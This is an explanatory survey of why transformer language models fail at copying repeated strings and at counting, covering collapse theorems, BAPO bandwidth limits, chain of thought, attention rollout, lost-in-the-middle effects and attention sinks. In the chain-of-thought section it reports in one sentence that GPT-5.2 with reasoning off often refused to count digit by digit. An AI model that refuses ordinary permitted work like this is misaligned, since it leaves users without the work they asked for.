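In 2024, Barbero and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5, then a leading Google model, a row of ones followed by a single 0 and asked for the last digit. The model began to answer 1 when the sequence reached about 300 digits. It did considerably better when the 0 came first and the question was about the first digit. Accuracy also improved when they added a hint that the answer was not necessarily 1, and when they replaced the row of ones with alternating ones and zeros.

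These results fit dispersion better than collapse in the strict sense. The theorem compares strings that end in different numbers of the same token, whereas this task was to notice one odd token. The hint helped without giving any information about the digits, so at least some information about the 0 was still available and the model had failed to use it. Learned habits are another explanation, because the most natural continuation of 300 ones is another 1. The improvement with alternating digits is hard to interpret, since a model that merely blurred such a string together would still find many zeros in it.

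Barbero and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 four counting tasks: adding up a row of ones, counting the ones in a row of ones, counting the ones in a random string with 70 per cent ones, and counting how often the word "car" appeared in a sentence. Errors grew quickly with length. The most common answer by far was 100, and they suggest that the model was estimating without counting. Collapse would lead a model to give neighbouring lengths the same answer, but it doesn't determine which answer. The preference for 100 must come from training, in which round numbers are common. A model that had never learned to count would also produce a cluster of answers at 100.

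The most direct evidence comes from Gemma 7B, whose internal states Barbero and colleagues could inspect. They put the question first and the digits last, as the theorem requires, and compared the final-layer states for two strings that differed by one repeated digit. With a string of ones, the difference was close to the limit of numerical precision at about 50 digits, but it shrank more slowly with varied digits. The measurement involves no written answer, so a tendency to write certain numbers can't explain it. The tokeniser could still affect the result by merging several ones into a single token, though Barbero and colleagues say they tried to limit this.

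They also found that a simple remedy, inserting a comma after every third digit in a copying prompt, kept the two final states well apart. The commas break up the long run of identical tokens at the end of the prompt. However, this experiment measured only the distance between states and did not test whether the copies were correct.

### Copying and counting in newer models

Recent models still fail at both tasks. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 letters. The models reproduced random strings almost perfectly but made many errors on long runs of one letter. Qwen3.5 answered one request to copy 300 b's with 79,984 characters, and at other times it stopped early or returned nothing.

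Tokenisation changes this task but doesn't remove the difficulty. One of OpenAI's tokenisers turns 300 b's into 75 copies of the token "bbbb", and 302 b's into the same 75 followed by "bb". The model can recognise the second string by its final "bb", but to distinguish 300 b's from 304 it has to tell 75 identical tokens from 76.

Guo and colleagues also prove an exact form of collapse that depends on how computers round sums. In bf16, repeatedly adding 1 stops having any effect at 256, because 257 needs nine binary digits and rounds back down. The sums inside a softmax can stop growing in the same way. Once they do, another copy of the token leaves the logits exactly unchanged, so a model that has correctly written the last b of a long run will keep writing b's, even if the model is made wider.

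The proof covers models that add the terms one at a time and encode position only by adjusting the scores, with an adjustment that stops changing beyond some distance. It doesn't cover RoPE, but small RoPE models had trouble with repetition too. Guo and colleagues trained them on strings of up to 2,000 letters, and near that length they copied 97 per cent of random strings but only 26 per cent of those made of one repeated letter. A two-layer model that encoded positions in the value vectors made no errors at the same length, even with 8-bit rounding in parts of its arithmetic, so low precision alone doesn't make the task impossible.

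In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a different explanation for copying errors. They suspect that models find their place partly by matching the last few tokens they wrote against the original, as an induction head does, instead of keeping track of position. In a repetitive string, the same few tokens occur in many places. To test this, they repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols up to a length of 1,000 and flipped some symbols at random. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all copied less accurately when more of the blocks stayed intact. In other tests, they used symbols that the tokenisers don't merge, and accuracy still fell with length, often to well below 50 per cent. They also trained a small RoPE model. During a failed copy, its last layer attended to the correct token but also to wrong ones nearby, at regular intervals.

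Under the matching explanation, the information is still present in the original tokens, but the model reads it from the wrong place. Collapse would instead make the states themselves indistinguishable. The blocks in this test contain different symbols and don't form one long run, so they fit the matching explanation better. Neither explanation covers every failure. According to *SepSeq* (2026), a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters copied lists of random three-decimal numbers perfectly up to 256 entries, got 14 per cent right between 257 and 512 entries, and got none right beyond that, even though such lists contain few repeats of any length.

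Counting failures are even more widespread. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count the identical items in a list without tools. They estimated the longest list that each model could usually count exactly. The median was 50 items and the maximum was 627, with Claude Fable 5 at 317. Across release years, the median rose 1.6-fold, while the amount of text that models accept grew about 80-fold. Most models can now count short lists. In *The Position Curse* (2026), versions of Qwen3.5 with at least 9 billion parameters counted up to 20 items almost perfectly, though they had trouble locating the last few items of a list.

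Several of Dai and Fan's results suggest that collapse is not the main cause:

- Their lists had a delimiter between every two items, so they already contained something like the comma remedy. The choice of delimiter mattered a great deal. One model counted the letter a up to 89 with commas and only up to 19 with section signs.
- In six open models, counting one kind of item among others was harder than counting identical items, although collapse should be worst with identical ones.
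- Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 short in 32 of its 47 errors past its limit, and the last digit of its answers stayed correct. Collapse should blur neighbouring numbers first, which would make the last digit the first to go. (This model reasons before it answers, so it may have lost the hundred in its reasoning.)

They also fitted a linear function to the states of the six open models to estimate the count. Beyond the length at which a model failed, its early layers still contained a signal that rose with the true count, but the last layer's signal fell as the count rose. Much of the loss therefore happens between the early layers and the last one. But no layer gave the exact count past that length, so the states for neighbouring counts may also have become too similar to tell apart.

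### How much information has to cross?

Collapse concerns prompts that are almost the same. *Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) studies the more general question of how much information about the earlier part of a prompt has to reach the later part before a model can answer. It uses a simplified model of a transformer called the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO).

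A cut at any point divides the input into a prefix and a suffix, and information can cross it in two ways. First, a function that reads only the prefix can send a summary of $a$ bits. It has no access to the suffix, which reproduces the effect of the causal mask. Second, an attention function that has access to the suffix can fetch up to $b$ individual tokens from the prefix, but it must evaluate each token separately. A third function computes the answer from the summary, the fetched tokens and the suffix. The numbers $a$ and $b$ are the prefix bandwidth and the attention bandwidth. All three functions have unlimited computing power and access to token positions, and the scheme must work wherever the input is cut. A problem is BAPO-easy if fixed values of $a$ and $b$ are enough for inputs of any length, and BAPO-hard otherwise.

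Checking whether two strings of equal length are identical is easy, because $a = b = 1$ is enough for strings of any length. If the strings are 1011 and 1001, written one after the other, and the cut falls after the fifth digit, the prefix contains the whole first string and the first digit of the second. One bit is enough to record whether that digit matches the first digit of the first string. The suffix contains the remaining digits, 001, and the attention function searches the first string for a digit that differs from its counterpart in the suffix. Here the third digits differ, so the strings are not identical. If the function found no mismatch and the bit recorded a match, the strings would be identical.

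MAJORITY, the problem of deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros, is hard. If a 200-digit string is cut in the middle, the first half can have anywhere from 0 to 100 ones. Suppose the summary of the first half is the same for 50 ones as for 51, and the second half contains exactly 50. The totals are then 100 and 101, so the correct answers are no and yes, but the model receives the same summary and the same suffix in both cases. The same argument applies to any two counts, so the summary has to distinguish all 101 of them, which takes 7 bits, and more for longer strings.

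Fetching individual digits doesn't avoid this problem. In the proof, the two prefixes have the same digits wherever the attention function would look and differ elsewhere. Schnabel and colleagues show that the summary must grow with $\log n$ even if the attention function can fetch $n^{0.99}$ of the $n$ tokens. They also prove that it is hard to decide whether a chain of arrows leads from one node of a graph to another, a problem called REACHABILITY.

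### Do real models have this limit?

The experiments tested two sizes each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 on inputs of about 6, 50, 100 and 200 elements, with 100 examples of each length and no written reasoning. Most models did well on the easy problems at every length. On the hard ones, accuracy was low or dropped quickly, and at length 200 no model did better than guessing. Results were similar on more practical tasks. The models were much better at finding the one negative review in a set of hotel reviews, an easy problem, than at judging whether most of the reviews were positive.

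The division into easy and hard problems predicts these failures well, but the exact bandwidths are less convincing. MAJORITY at length 200 needs a summary of at most 8 bits, but a transformer's state consists of thousands of numbers. The researchers argue that the *effective* bandwidth of trained models is small, and say they don't know why. Their MAJORITY examples were also as close as possible, with about 101 of one digit and 100 of the other. A head that averages such a string gets 0.4975 or 0.5025, and later layers have to turn that small difference into a confident yes or no. The failure could therefore come from the same averaging that makes counting difficult.

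BAPO also assumes perfect knowledge of positions, which the copying experiments give good reason to doubt. Schnabel and colleagues themselves found that models did poorly on the easy problem of deciding whether two strings of zeros and ones ever have a 1 in the same place. They consider positional information the likely cause of the errors.

### Writing out the intermediate steps

A model can compensate for a narrow channel by using it many times. In chain of thought, the model writes intermediate steps before its answer, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. For MAJORITY, it could go through the string and write a running count. Each step then needs only the previous count and the next digit.

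Schnabel and colleagues prove that, with chain of thought, a BAPO with a 2-bit summary and 3 fetched tokens can solve every problem that a computer can solve. In the proof, the BAPO simulates a Turing machine, an abstract computer that changes one symbol at a time on a tape, and writes out the whole tape in its chain of thought after every step. Nearly every symbol is copied from the previous version of the tape, so producing it requires only a few earlier tokens. However, the number of written tokens can become impractically large.

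In *Reasoning about Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) later worked out the minimum number of chain-of-thought tokens needed. For MAJORITY and REACHABILITY, the number must grow at least in proportion to the input. They also found a flaw in the original definition. If the input appears twice in a row, every cut leaves a complete copy on one side, and because both sides have unlimited computing power, a single bit is enough to solve any problem. Their corrected definition requires the summary itself to be computable within the same bandwidth limits. The results on hardness and on the power of chain of thought still hold under this definition.

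Experiments partly agree with the theory. When Schnabel and colleagues allowed about 250 words of reasoning, the models improved modestly on shorter inputs. Without that limit, the reasoning models o3 and, to a lesser extent, Gemini 2.5 Flash did extremely well, sometimes using more than 10,000 tokens. In tests by Tomlinson and colleagues with up to 101 elements, GPT-5.2 fell to chance without reasoning and was almost perfect with it, and the number of reasoning tokens rose roughly in line with input length. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on the longest MAJORITY strings but got only about 75 per cent right. With its built-in reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2 often refused to count digit by digit or immediately gave a wrong total.

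Barbero and colleagues, by contrast, maintain that models still can't solve such tasks with chain of thought. Their view rests on the collapse proof's assumption that attention to any single token fades as the prompt grows, whereas the BAPO theorem assumes that attention can pick out exact tokens at any distance. A model that counts identical letters by writing a running total will find every step easy if it can locate, say, the 57th letter when it needs to. If it can't, prompts with $n$ and $n+1$ letters lead to nearly the same state at each step, so the model writes the same reasoning for both and gets at least one of the totals wrong.

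For identical items, the evidence is closer to Barbero and colleagues' view. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, the median model wrote 224 times as many tokens, but the median change in how far models could count was zero. Some individual models gained or lost a lot. Dai and Fan suggest this is because a note such as "57 so far" helps only if the model can identify where in the list it made the note, which is difficult when the items are identical. Numbering the items one by one doesn't solve this, because the model still has to stop at the right item, as it does when copying a run of b's. On tasks whose intermediate results have names that the model can look up, three of the models handled loads up to several times their counting limits.

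Landmarks help but don't remove the effect of length. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) reports on models that counted up to 20 target items scattered through long passages. Reasoning made them more accurate at high counts, but their accuracy still fell as the passages grew. A simple approximation treats each of the $N$ retrievals as an independent step that fails with probability $\gamma$, so the whole count succeeds with probability $(1-\gamma)^N$. If $\gamma$ is 2 per cent, a count of 20 is correct only about two thirds of the time. $\gamma$ also rises with the length of the passage.

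## Does depth concentrate influence on the first token?

In the three-token example with even attention, the first token's share of the rollout weight is 33 per cent after one layer, 61 per cent after two, 89 per cent after four and 99.8 per cent after ten. Wu and colleagues prove that in any network with a causal mask and only attention layers, the rollout weight of every token converges exponentially to the first token as depth increases, whatever the text is about.

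### Why the weight collects at the start

The theorem assumes that the query and key matrices stay bounded in size from layer to layer, and that the products of the value matrices do too. The attention scores then stay within a fixed range, so softmax gives every token that a reader may attend to at least some minimum weight $\varepsilon$. After $L$ layers, the rollout weight that token $i$ gives to input token $j$ satisfies

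$$P^{(L)}_{ij} \le \left(1-(j-1)\,\varepsilon\right)^{L} \qquad (1 < j \le i)$$

The proof is short if we treat rollout as a random walk down through the layers. Because of the causal mask, each step can only stay at the current token or move to an earlier one. A walk that ends at token $j$ therefore cannot have visited any of the $j-1$ earlier tokens, and each step moves to one of them with a probability of at least $(j-1)\varepsilon$. Once the walk reaches token 1, it stays there, because token 1 can attend only to itself.

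The bound is very loose. For 1,000 tokens with even attention, $\varepsilon$ is 1/1,000, and after 28 layers the bound still allows 97 per cent of the weight to lie outside the first token. The true figure is about 0.0004 per cent, because each step moves the walk to a random position between the first token and its current position, which on average halves its distance from the first token.

Wu and colleagues extend the result to other masks using the concept of a center node, a node from which every token can be reached by following arrows. Under a causal mask, only token 1 is a center node. It remains one under a sliding-window mask, so the weight still converges to it, but more slowly, because the walk may need several steps to reach it. A prefix mask, which lets the first $K$ tokens attend to one another, makes all $K$ of them center nodes. The weight then converges to the group, with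 each token in it keeping a share above zero.

### Positional encodings pull the other way

Many models favour nearby tokens by design. ALiBi, an alternative to RoPE, subtracts $m$ times the distance between two tokens from their attention score, so within one layer the weight falls exponentially with distance. Across layers, distant tokens make up some of the loss because they have more routes. Wu and colleagues show that the rollout weight of a token $x$ positions back behaves like

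$$\binom{x+L-1}{x}\,e^{-mx}$$

The first factor is the number of routes. The second is the distance penalty, which is the same for every route because the steps always add up to $x$. The product peaks at about $x = (L-1)/(e^m-1)$. With 28 layers, that is 22 positions back for $m = 0.8$ and 257 positions back for $m = 0.1$. These positions are approximate because the formula ignores constant factors. Adding layers moves the peak further back, until it reaches the start of the prompt. They find a similar trade-off for RoPE, with a much weaker decay, if the model relies mainly on the slowly rotating parts of its queries and keys.

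They also trained small attention-only networks to find a matching item among eight. The answer was equally likely to be at any position in the training data, yet the networks favoured earlier positions, and deeper networks did so more strongly. ALiBi's penalty reduced this preference more than RoPE did.

Trained language models don't behave as the theorem predicts. Some have 80 layers and still respond to the latest tokens. Herasimchyk and colleagues say that Wu and colleagues recognised this mismatch and left it as an open problem.

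### Adding the residual connection

The theorem leaves out the residual connection. If half of the weight stays on each token, as in Abnar and Zuidema's convention, the matrix for the three-token example becomes

$$R = \tfrac12 I + \tfrac12 A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/4 & 3/4 & 0 \\ 1/6 & 1/6 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Over two layers, the first token's three routes have weights of 12/72, 3/72 and 8/72, which add up to 23/72. The second token gets 17/72 and the third gets 32/72. These totals form the small U-shape that appeared earlier. The table shows what happens in deeper networks.

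| Layers | Shares of tokens 1, 2 and 3, attention only | Shares with half the weight on the residual connection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 17%, 17%, 67% |
| 2 | 61%, 28%, 11% | 32%, 24%, 44% |
| 3 | 79%, 18%, 4% | 45%, 25%, 30% |
| 4 | 89%, 10%, 1% | 56%, 24%, 20% |
| 10 | 99.8%, 0.2%, 0.0% | 90%, 8%, 2% |

The U-shape is gone by the fourth layer, and after ten layers the first token has nearly all the influence. A residual connection with a fixed weight therefore delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it.

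Herasimchyk and colleagues let the weight vary between layers. They write the matrix of layer $t$ as

$$R^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_t)\,I + \lambda_t A^{(t)}$$

where $\lambda_t$, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the new state that comes from attention. They estimate it from the size of the state before the layer, $x$, the size of the attention output, $a$, and the size of their sum:

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\|x+a\| + \|a\| - \|x\|}{2\,\|x+a\|}$$

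Suppose the state has length 10 and attention adds a vector of length 2. Then $\lambda_t$ is 0.17 if the two vectors point the same way, 0.11 if they are perpendicular, and 0 if they point in opposite directions.

In this model, three forces shape the last token's rollout weights:

- The causal mask produces primacy, a greater influence of the earliest tokens. For any $k$, an additional layer can only increase the total weight on the first $k$ tokens or leave it unchanged.
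- The residual connection produces recency, a greater influence of the latest tokens. Lowering any $\lambda_t$ moves weight towards the end.
- Positional encodings that favour nearby tokens also move weight towards the end.

The proofs assume that a later token never places its attention further towards the start than an earlier token does. Herasimchyk and colleagues tested this assumption on the averaged attention matrices of ten models. They found exceptions in at most one in a million comparisons for models with ALiBi and in about four in a thousand for models with RoPE.

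### When does the weight collapse?

With infinitely many layers, all the weight collapses onto the first token if the sum of the $\lambda_t$ is infinite. If the sum is finite, every token keeps some weight on its own starting state.

At layer $t$, the random walk skips the attention step with probability $1-\lambda_t$, so the expected number of attention steps is the sum of the $\lambda_t$. If that sum is finite, the walk has some chance of never leaving its starting position. If it is infinite, the walk keeps taking attention steps, each with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ of landing on token 1.

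With $\lambda_t$ fixed at 1/2, the sum of the $\lambda_t$ grows without limit, which is why the U-shape in the table disappears. If $\lambda_t$ is 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the sum is 1, and the shares of the three tokens settle at 31, 22 and 47 per cent. The $\lambda_t$ must shrink fast enough to keep the sum finite. If they are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the sum is infinite, so collapse still occurs, but much more slowly.

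A real model has a limited number of layers, so its sum is always finite, and the theorem can't distinguish real models that collapse from those that don't. The bound for finite depth still applies, and it limits the weight on token $j$ to at most $\exp(-(j-1)\,\varepsilon\sum_t\lambda_t)$. The total amount of mixing therefore matters more than the number of layers. A model with 80 layers that each mix in a little can be further from collapse than one with 20 layers that each mix in a lot.

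### Tests on trained models

Herasimchyk and colleagues compared rollout with measured influence in ten open models, with 3 to 176 billion parameters, on three collections of text. They measured each token's influence by the gradient of the predicted token's probability with respect to that token's starting state, averaged over many prompts. They compared profiles using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance weight has to move to turn one profile into the other, here as a fraction of the prompt's length. The table gives the average distance between each version of rollout and the measured influence.

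| Test | Attention only | Half on the residual connection | Measured $\lambda_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 combinations of model and text collection, 256 tokens | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| 10 models, 256 tokens, influence measured by blanking out tokens | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 10 models, 2,048 tokens | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.10 |

For the models with ALiBi, the paper sets the part of the attention scores that depends on content to zero, so the prediction uses only the mask, the fixed distance penalties and the measured $\lambda_t$. This doesn't work for RoPE, which acts by rotating the content vectors. For the RoPE models, the paper instead averages the contributions of tokens over many prompts and includes the value and output matrices.

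Much of the drop in distance from 0.62 to 0.09 may come simply from avoiding collapse onto the first token. Attention-only rollout puts nearly all its weight on that token, so its distance of 0.62 is roughly the average position of the measured influence. A flat profile has an average position of 0.5, so it would be off by at least about 0.12. The best fits, for MPT-30B and Falcon 7B, are well below 0.12, with distances of 0.02 to 0.05 on all three collections, while the worst fit has a distance of 0.19.

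The result also depends on the formula for $\lambda_t$. A simpler formula, the size of the attention output divided by the sum of the two sizes, gave an average distance of 0.24 instead of 0.10 on one collection, and 0.48 for the largest Qwen2.5 model, but it was better for three of the five ALiBi models. The other approximations hardly matter. Averaging each layer's matrices over prompts before multiplying them, rather than after, changed the profile by less than 0.007. All these figures are for averages over many texts, and a good average profile doesn't guarantee accurate scores for single prompts.

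An intervention is a harder test because the prediction is made before the measurement. In one experiment, the attention output in every layer of six models was multiplied by 0.8 or 1.2, and rollout predicted how the influence of the first 26 and last 26 tokens would change. All 24 predictions had the right direction, although in four cases the measured change was too small to distinguish from zero. The predicted sizes were much less accurate. With a factor of 0.8, rollout predicted that the last 26 tokens would gain 7.0 percentage points of influence in Qwen3-8B and 6.0 in Falcon 7B, but the measured gains were 2.3 and 0.2. The predictions assume fixed attention weights, but in the real model, scaling the attention output in one layer changes the states, and therefore the attention weights, in later layers.

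### The profile before training

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) studies untrained models, whose weights are random. The dot products of random queries and keys are close to zero, so softmax spreads attention almost evenly, and token $i$ gives each token it can attend to a weight of about $1/i$. The matrix with weights of exactly $1/i$ is called the Cesàro matrix, and the matrix $A$ in the three-token example is its $3 \times 3$ case.

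For long prompts, let $x$ be a token's position as a fraction of the prompt's length. With attention alone, the influence density after $H$ layers (the weight per unit of length) is

$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

Each layer multiplies the walk's position by a random number between 0 and 1, so the position after $H$ layers has the density of a product of $H$ such numbers. For one layer, this density is flat. For two layers, it is $\ln(1/x)$, which rises steeply towards the start and falls to zero at the end. For many layers, the $(H-1)!$ in its denominator makes it tiny everywhere except near the start.

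With a residual connection and a fixed mixing weight $\alpha$ in place of $\lambda_t$, the walk takes only some of the $H$ possible attention steps. It takes none with probability $(1-\alpha)^H$ and remains at the last token. Otherwise it takes $r$ steps, and the density is a weighted average of the curves above:

$$\sum_{r=1}^{H}\binom{H}{r}\alpha^r(1-\alpha)^{H-r}\,\rho_r(x)$$

With 24 layers, 2,048 tokens and $\alpha = 0.1$, the last token gets 8.0 per cent of the weight and the first gets 2.4 per cent. The middle token, 1,024, gets 0.02 per cent, compared with an even share of 0.05 per cent. It still gets almost half an even share because routes with only one or two attention steps contribute most of its weight, whereas Chowdhury describes the middle as a dead zone that shrinks with the factorial of the depth.

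The second-to-last token gets only 0.01 per cent of the influence, less than the middle. The right arm of this U-shape is therefore just the last token, whereas in trained models the recency effect extends over many tokens.

Chowdhury tested the formula on an untrained Qwen2 model with 24 layers and 0.5 billion parameters. He measured the gradient at each of 2,048 positions. The resulting profile had a Wasserstein distance of 0.02 from the predicted one and a rank correlation of 0.99 with it. Removing RoPE hardly changed the profile, since rotating a random vector gives another random vector. Untrained GPT-2 models, which encode positions differently, also had a U-shaped profile. The shape therefore requires neither training nor a positional encoding that favours nearby tokens.

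Chowdhury then measured the trained version of the same Qwen2 model on 200 documents. Influence was still U-shaped, but the rise at the end was spread over the last 10 to 15 per cent of the tokens. Joining 300-token pieces of different documents produced extra spikes where the pieces met. The ratio between the highest and lowest influence was about 100 before training and about 1,000 after it. He concludes that standard training fails to overcome the valley that existed before training, but the tenfold increase means that training also accounts for much of the trained model's valley.

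### Is the argument circular, and is the shape inevitable?

Chowdhury argues that Herasimchyk and colleagues' theory is partly circular. They present the U-shape as a product of the architecture, but they measure the $\lambda_t$ on trained models, so their input already includes the effects of training.

Chowdhury is right that their fits can't separate architecture from training, because training determines how large the attention outputs are, and so also determines the $\lambda_t$. But the prediction avoids the more serious circularity of using measured influence to predict influence. The $\lambda_t$ come from an ordinary forward pass, and the intervention test used values from before the change. Chowdhury's mixing weight $\alpha$ has a similar problem, because he calls it a fitted parameter. If he chose it to match the measured curve, part of that agreement comes from the fitting.

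Chowdhury's experiment shows that a U-shape can arise without training, and tests by Herasimchyk and colleagues show that a few measured quantities predict a trained model's average profile. Neither study shows what the trained profile would have been under a different training procedure.

The mask and the residual connection don't guarantee a U-shape either. Herasimchyk and colleagues give a counterexample with three tokens, in which token 2 places 99 per cent of its attention on itself and token 3 places 98 per cent on token 2. With moderate mixing, the tokens' shares of influence are 2, 84 and 14 per cent, so the middle token dominates.

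Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, make the same point about gradients. If all the value matrices are zero, attention moves no information, and the causal mask has no effect on which tokens matter. If a network consists only of residual connections and its training loss counts every position equally, every token has the same influence. If the loss counted only the last token's prediction, the last token would have all the influence.

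Another of their examples shows a limit of rollout. Suppose attention and the residual connection each contribute more at the two ends than in the middle, but with opposite signs at the ends. If the residual connection contributes 1, ½ and 1, and attention contributes −1, ½ and −1, the totals are 0, 1 and 0, so all the influence is in the middle. Rollout can't represent this cancellation because its weights are never negative.

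Huan and Yuan also prove a sufficient condition for a U-shape. Roughly, attention's contribution at the start and the residual connection's contribution at the end must each exceed everything that reaches the middle, by a margin that allows for cancellation. These quantities can be estimated for a given model, but their experiments are small simulations with 48 positions.

### Does this explain "lost in the middle"?

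In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that language models often use information in the middle of a prompt poorly, an effect they called "lost in the middle". *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024) describes their two tests. In one, the model had to answer a question from a set of documents, and they varied the position of the document containing the answer. In the other, it had to find the value for a given key in a long list. Accuracy was highest when the information was near the beginning or end. The models included GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 1.3, according to *Self-Describing Structured Data with Dual-Layer Guidance* (2026), and models built for long inputs had the same weakness.

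A U-shaped influence profile measures how much an average token at each position affects the next word of ordinary text, while a retrieval question concerns one particular token or sentence. The model can give that sentence a large attention weight because it matches the question, even if tokens in the middle have little influence on average. The profile alone therefore doesn't explain retrieval accuracy. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection to task performance for future work, and Chowdhury says he doesn't claim that gradient size directly measures retrieval accuracy.

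The architecture may make the middle of a prompt harder to learn from, but it doesn't determine how well a trained model retrieves from it. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) follows Hunyuan-A13B, an open model from Tencent, through additional training on long texts. In prompts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model was weakest at retrieving a sentence located 30 to 80 per cent of the way through. More training substantially reduced this weakness, even though the model's causal mask and residual connections remained.

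### Explanations based on training and normalisation

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, argue that the effect is an adaptation to what training requires. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 items. When the task was to recall the whole list in any order, the models recalled nearly everything but tended to start with the first items. When the task was to recall only the last few items, the models showed recency. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks at once developed a U-shaped accuracy curve. The Llama model still recalled nearly everything but began from both ends of the list.

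Wu and colleagues' experiments with small networks support the same conclusion. Accuracy was U-shaped when the training data placed the answers at both ends, but not when the data favoured one position or none. But the architecture limited what the networks could learn. With a causal mask and no positional encoding, they learned a preference for the first position but not for the last.

Salvatore and colleagues also tested two other designs on whole-list recall. T5, a transformer whose encoder lets tokens attend in both directions, showed no primacy, which fits the theory that the causal mask causes it. A recurrent network, which has no attention graph of the kind discussed here, showed strong primacy, so primacy can also arise without a growing number of attention routes, perhaps from processing tokens in order alone. In the trained models, disrupting attention sinks (tokens that attract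 attention regardless of meaning) removed primacy and impaired whole-list recall but did not affect recall of the last few items.

Normalisation may also contribute to recency bias. In *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025) start from the same mismatch as Herasimchyk and colleagues: theory predicts a bias towards early tokens, but real decoders usually favour late ones. They attribute the difference to LayerNorm, a common normalisation step that rescales each token's state.

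A simple case shows how rescaling could do this. Suppose the original states are orthogonal vectors of length 1, and the first layer replaces each state with the plain average of all states up to that point. The averages for tokens $i$ and $j$, with $j$ earlier, have a dot product of $1/i$, which is the same for every $j$. After rescaling both to length 1, the dot product is $\sqrt{j/i}$. For token 100, this is 0.1 with token 1, 0.71 with token 50 and 0.99 with token 99. If the second layer attends to similar states, it will favour the nearest tokens.

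Herasimchyk and colleagues note that Kim and colleagues study the ordering of attention scores in a second layer, not influence across a whole model. Herasimchyk and colleagues also predict the profiles of ALiBi models without a separate term for normalisation. LayerNorm could still affect their calculation indirectly, since it affects the size of the attention outputs and therefore the measured $\lambda_t$.

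How the balance changes inside a trained model is less clear. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, measured how much each position contributes to next-word prediction at each layer. Recency increased steadily from layer to layer, while primacy was slight and faded. One would expect the opposite if primacy dominated deep models, although the result doesn't directly contradict the theorem, which concerns all the layers multiplied together. Scrambling the words left these positional profiles unchanged, which suggests that the profiles don't depend on meaning. But function words such as "the" and "of" had more recency and content words more primacy, which a theory based only on positions doesn't predict.

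## Why do trained models put so much attention on the first token?

Under a causal mask, the first token gathers rollout weight over many layers even if no single head favours it. In trained models, many heads also favour it within a single layer, with most tokens putting most of their attention on it, whatever token it is. Xiao, Tian and colleagues called such tokens attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). They wanted to run models on endless text by keeping only a moving window of recent tokens, but this worked badly unless they also kept the first few tokens. When they trained a model with a dedicated token at the start of every text, keeping that one token was enough.

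Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, count a head as a sink head if the first token receives more than 30 per cent of its attention on average. If each token in a 64-token text attended equally to itself and every earlier token, the first token would receive 7 per cent. By this count, 99 per cent of the heads in Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, are sink heads. On random tokens the figure is 91 per cent, so the pattern hardly depends on meaning. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, raised the threshold to 80 per cent and found that 78 per cent of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B passed it. This figure is the share of heads, not the share of attention as their introduction states, but it implies that the first token gets at least 63 per cent of the attention (0.783 × 0.8).

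### Attention weight, rollout weight and influence

A token can have a large rollout weight without being a sink, as the first token does in the three-token example with even attention. A sink can also have little influence if its value vector is small. Suppose a token gives 80 per cent of its attention to the first token and 10 per cent to each of two others, and their value vectors have lengths 0.1, 2 and 2. The first token then contributes a vector of length 0.08, and the others contribute vectors of length 0.2 each. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors in Llama 3 8B are much shorter than average.

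The first token's keys are short too, but it gets a large attention weight because they point in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries. A dot product depends on the angle between two vectors as well as their lengths. The keys point this way because a few entries in the first token's state, called massive activations, become thousands of times larger than usual within the first layers. After normalisation, these entries dominate the state and make the token's key unlike any other. Later text can't change this key because the first token can attend only to itself.

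Barbero and colleagues describe a first-layer head in Gemma 7B that shows why a sink is useful. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to the start token, a special token that many models place before every text. The apostrophe has the longest value vector in this head and the start token has the shortest, so the head changes a token's state a lot when the token follows an apostrophe and hardly at all when it doesn't.

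A model may depend on a sink even if the sink passes on almost no information. Barbero and colleagues trained models with 120 million parameters on texts that always began with the start token. When they left it out at test time, the share of sink heads fell from 91 per cent to 0.05 per cent, and the loss, a measure of error in predicting the next token, rose from 2.69 to 7.56. The loss probably rose because attention moved to tokens with longer value vectors, so heads that should have done nothing changed the states. A gradient at the start token can fail to show this dependence, because it measures the effect of changing the token slightly, not of removing it. Some sinks may also carry information. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper about models that process images and text, cites an analysis in which the sink holds global information that shapes the output.

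### Rank collapse and over-mixing

One explanation of why heads need a way to do nothing starts from a 2021 theorem by Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas. They proved that all token states converge as layers are added to a network made only of attention layers. This is called rank collapse, because a matrix whose rows are all equal has rank one. Arroyo and colleagues treat it as the counterpart of over-smoothing in graph neural networks, where repeated averaging over neighbours makes all the nodes alike.

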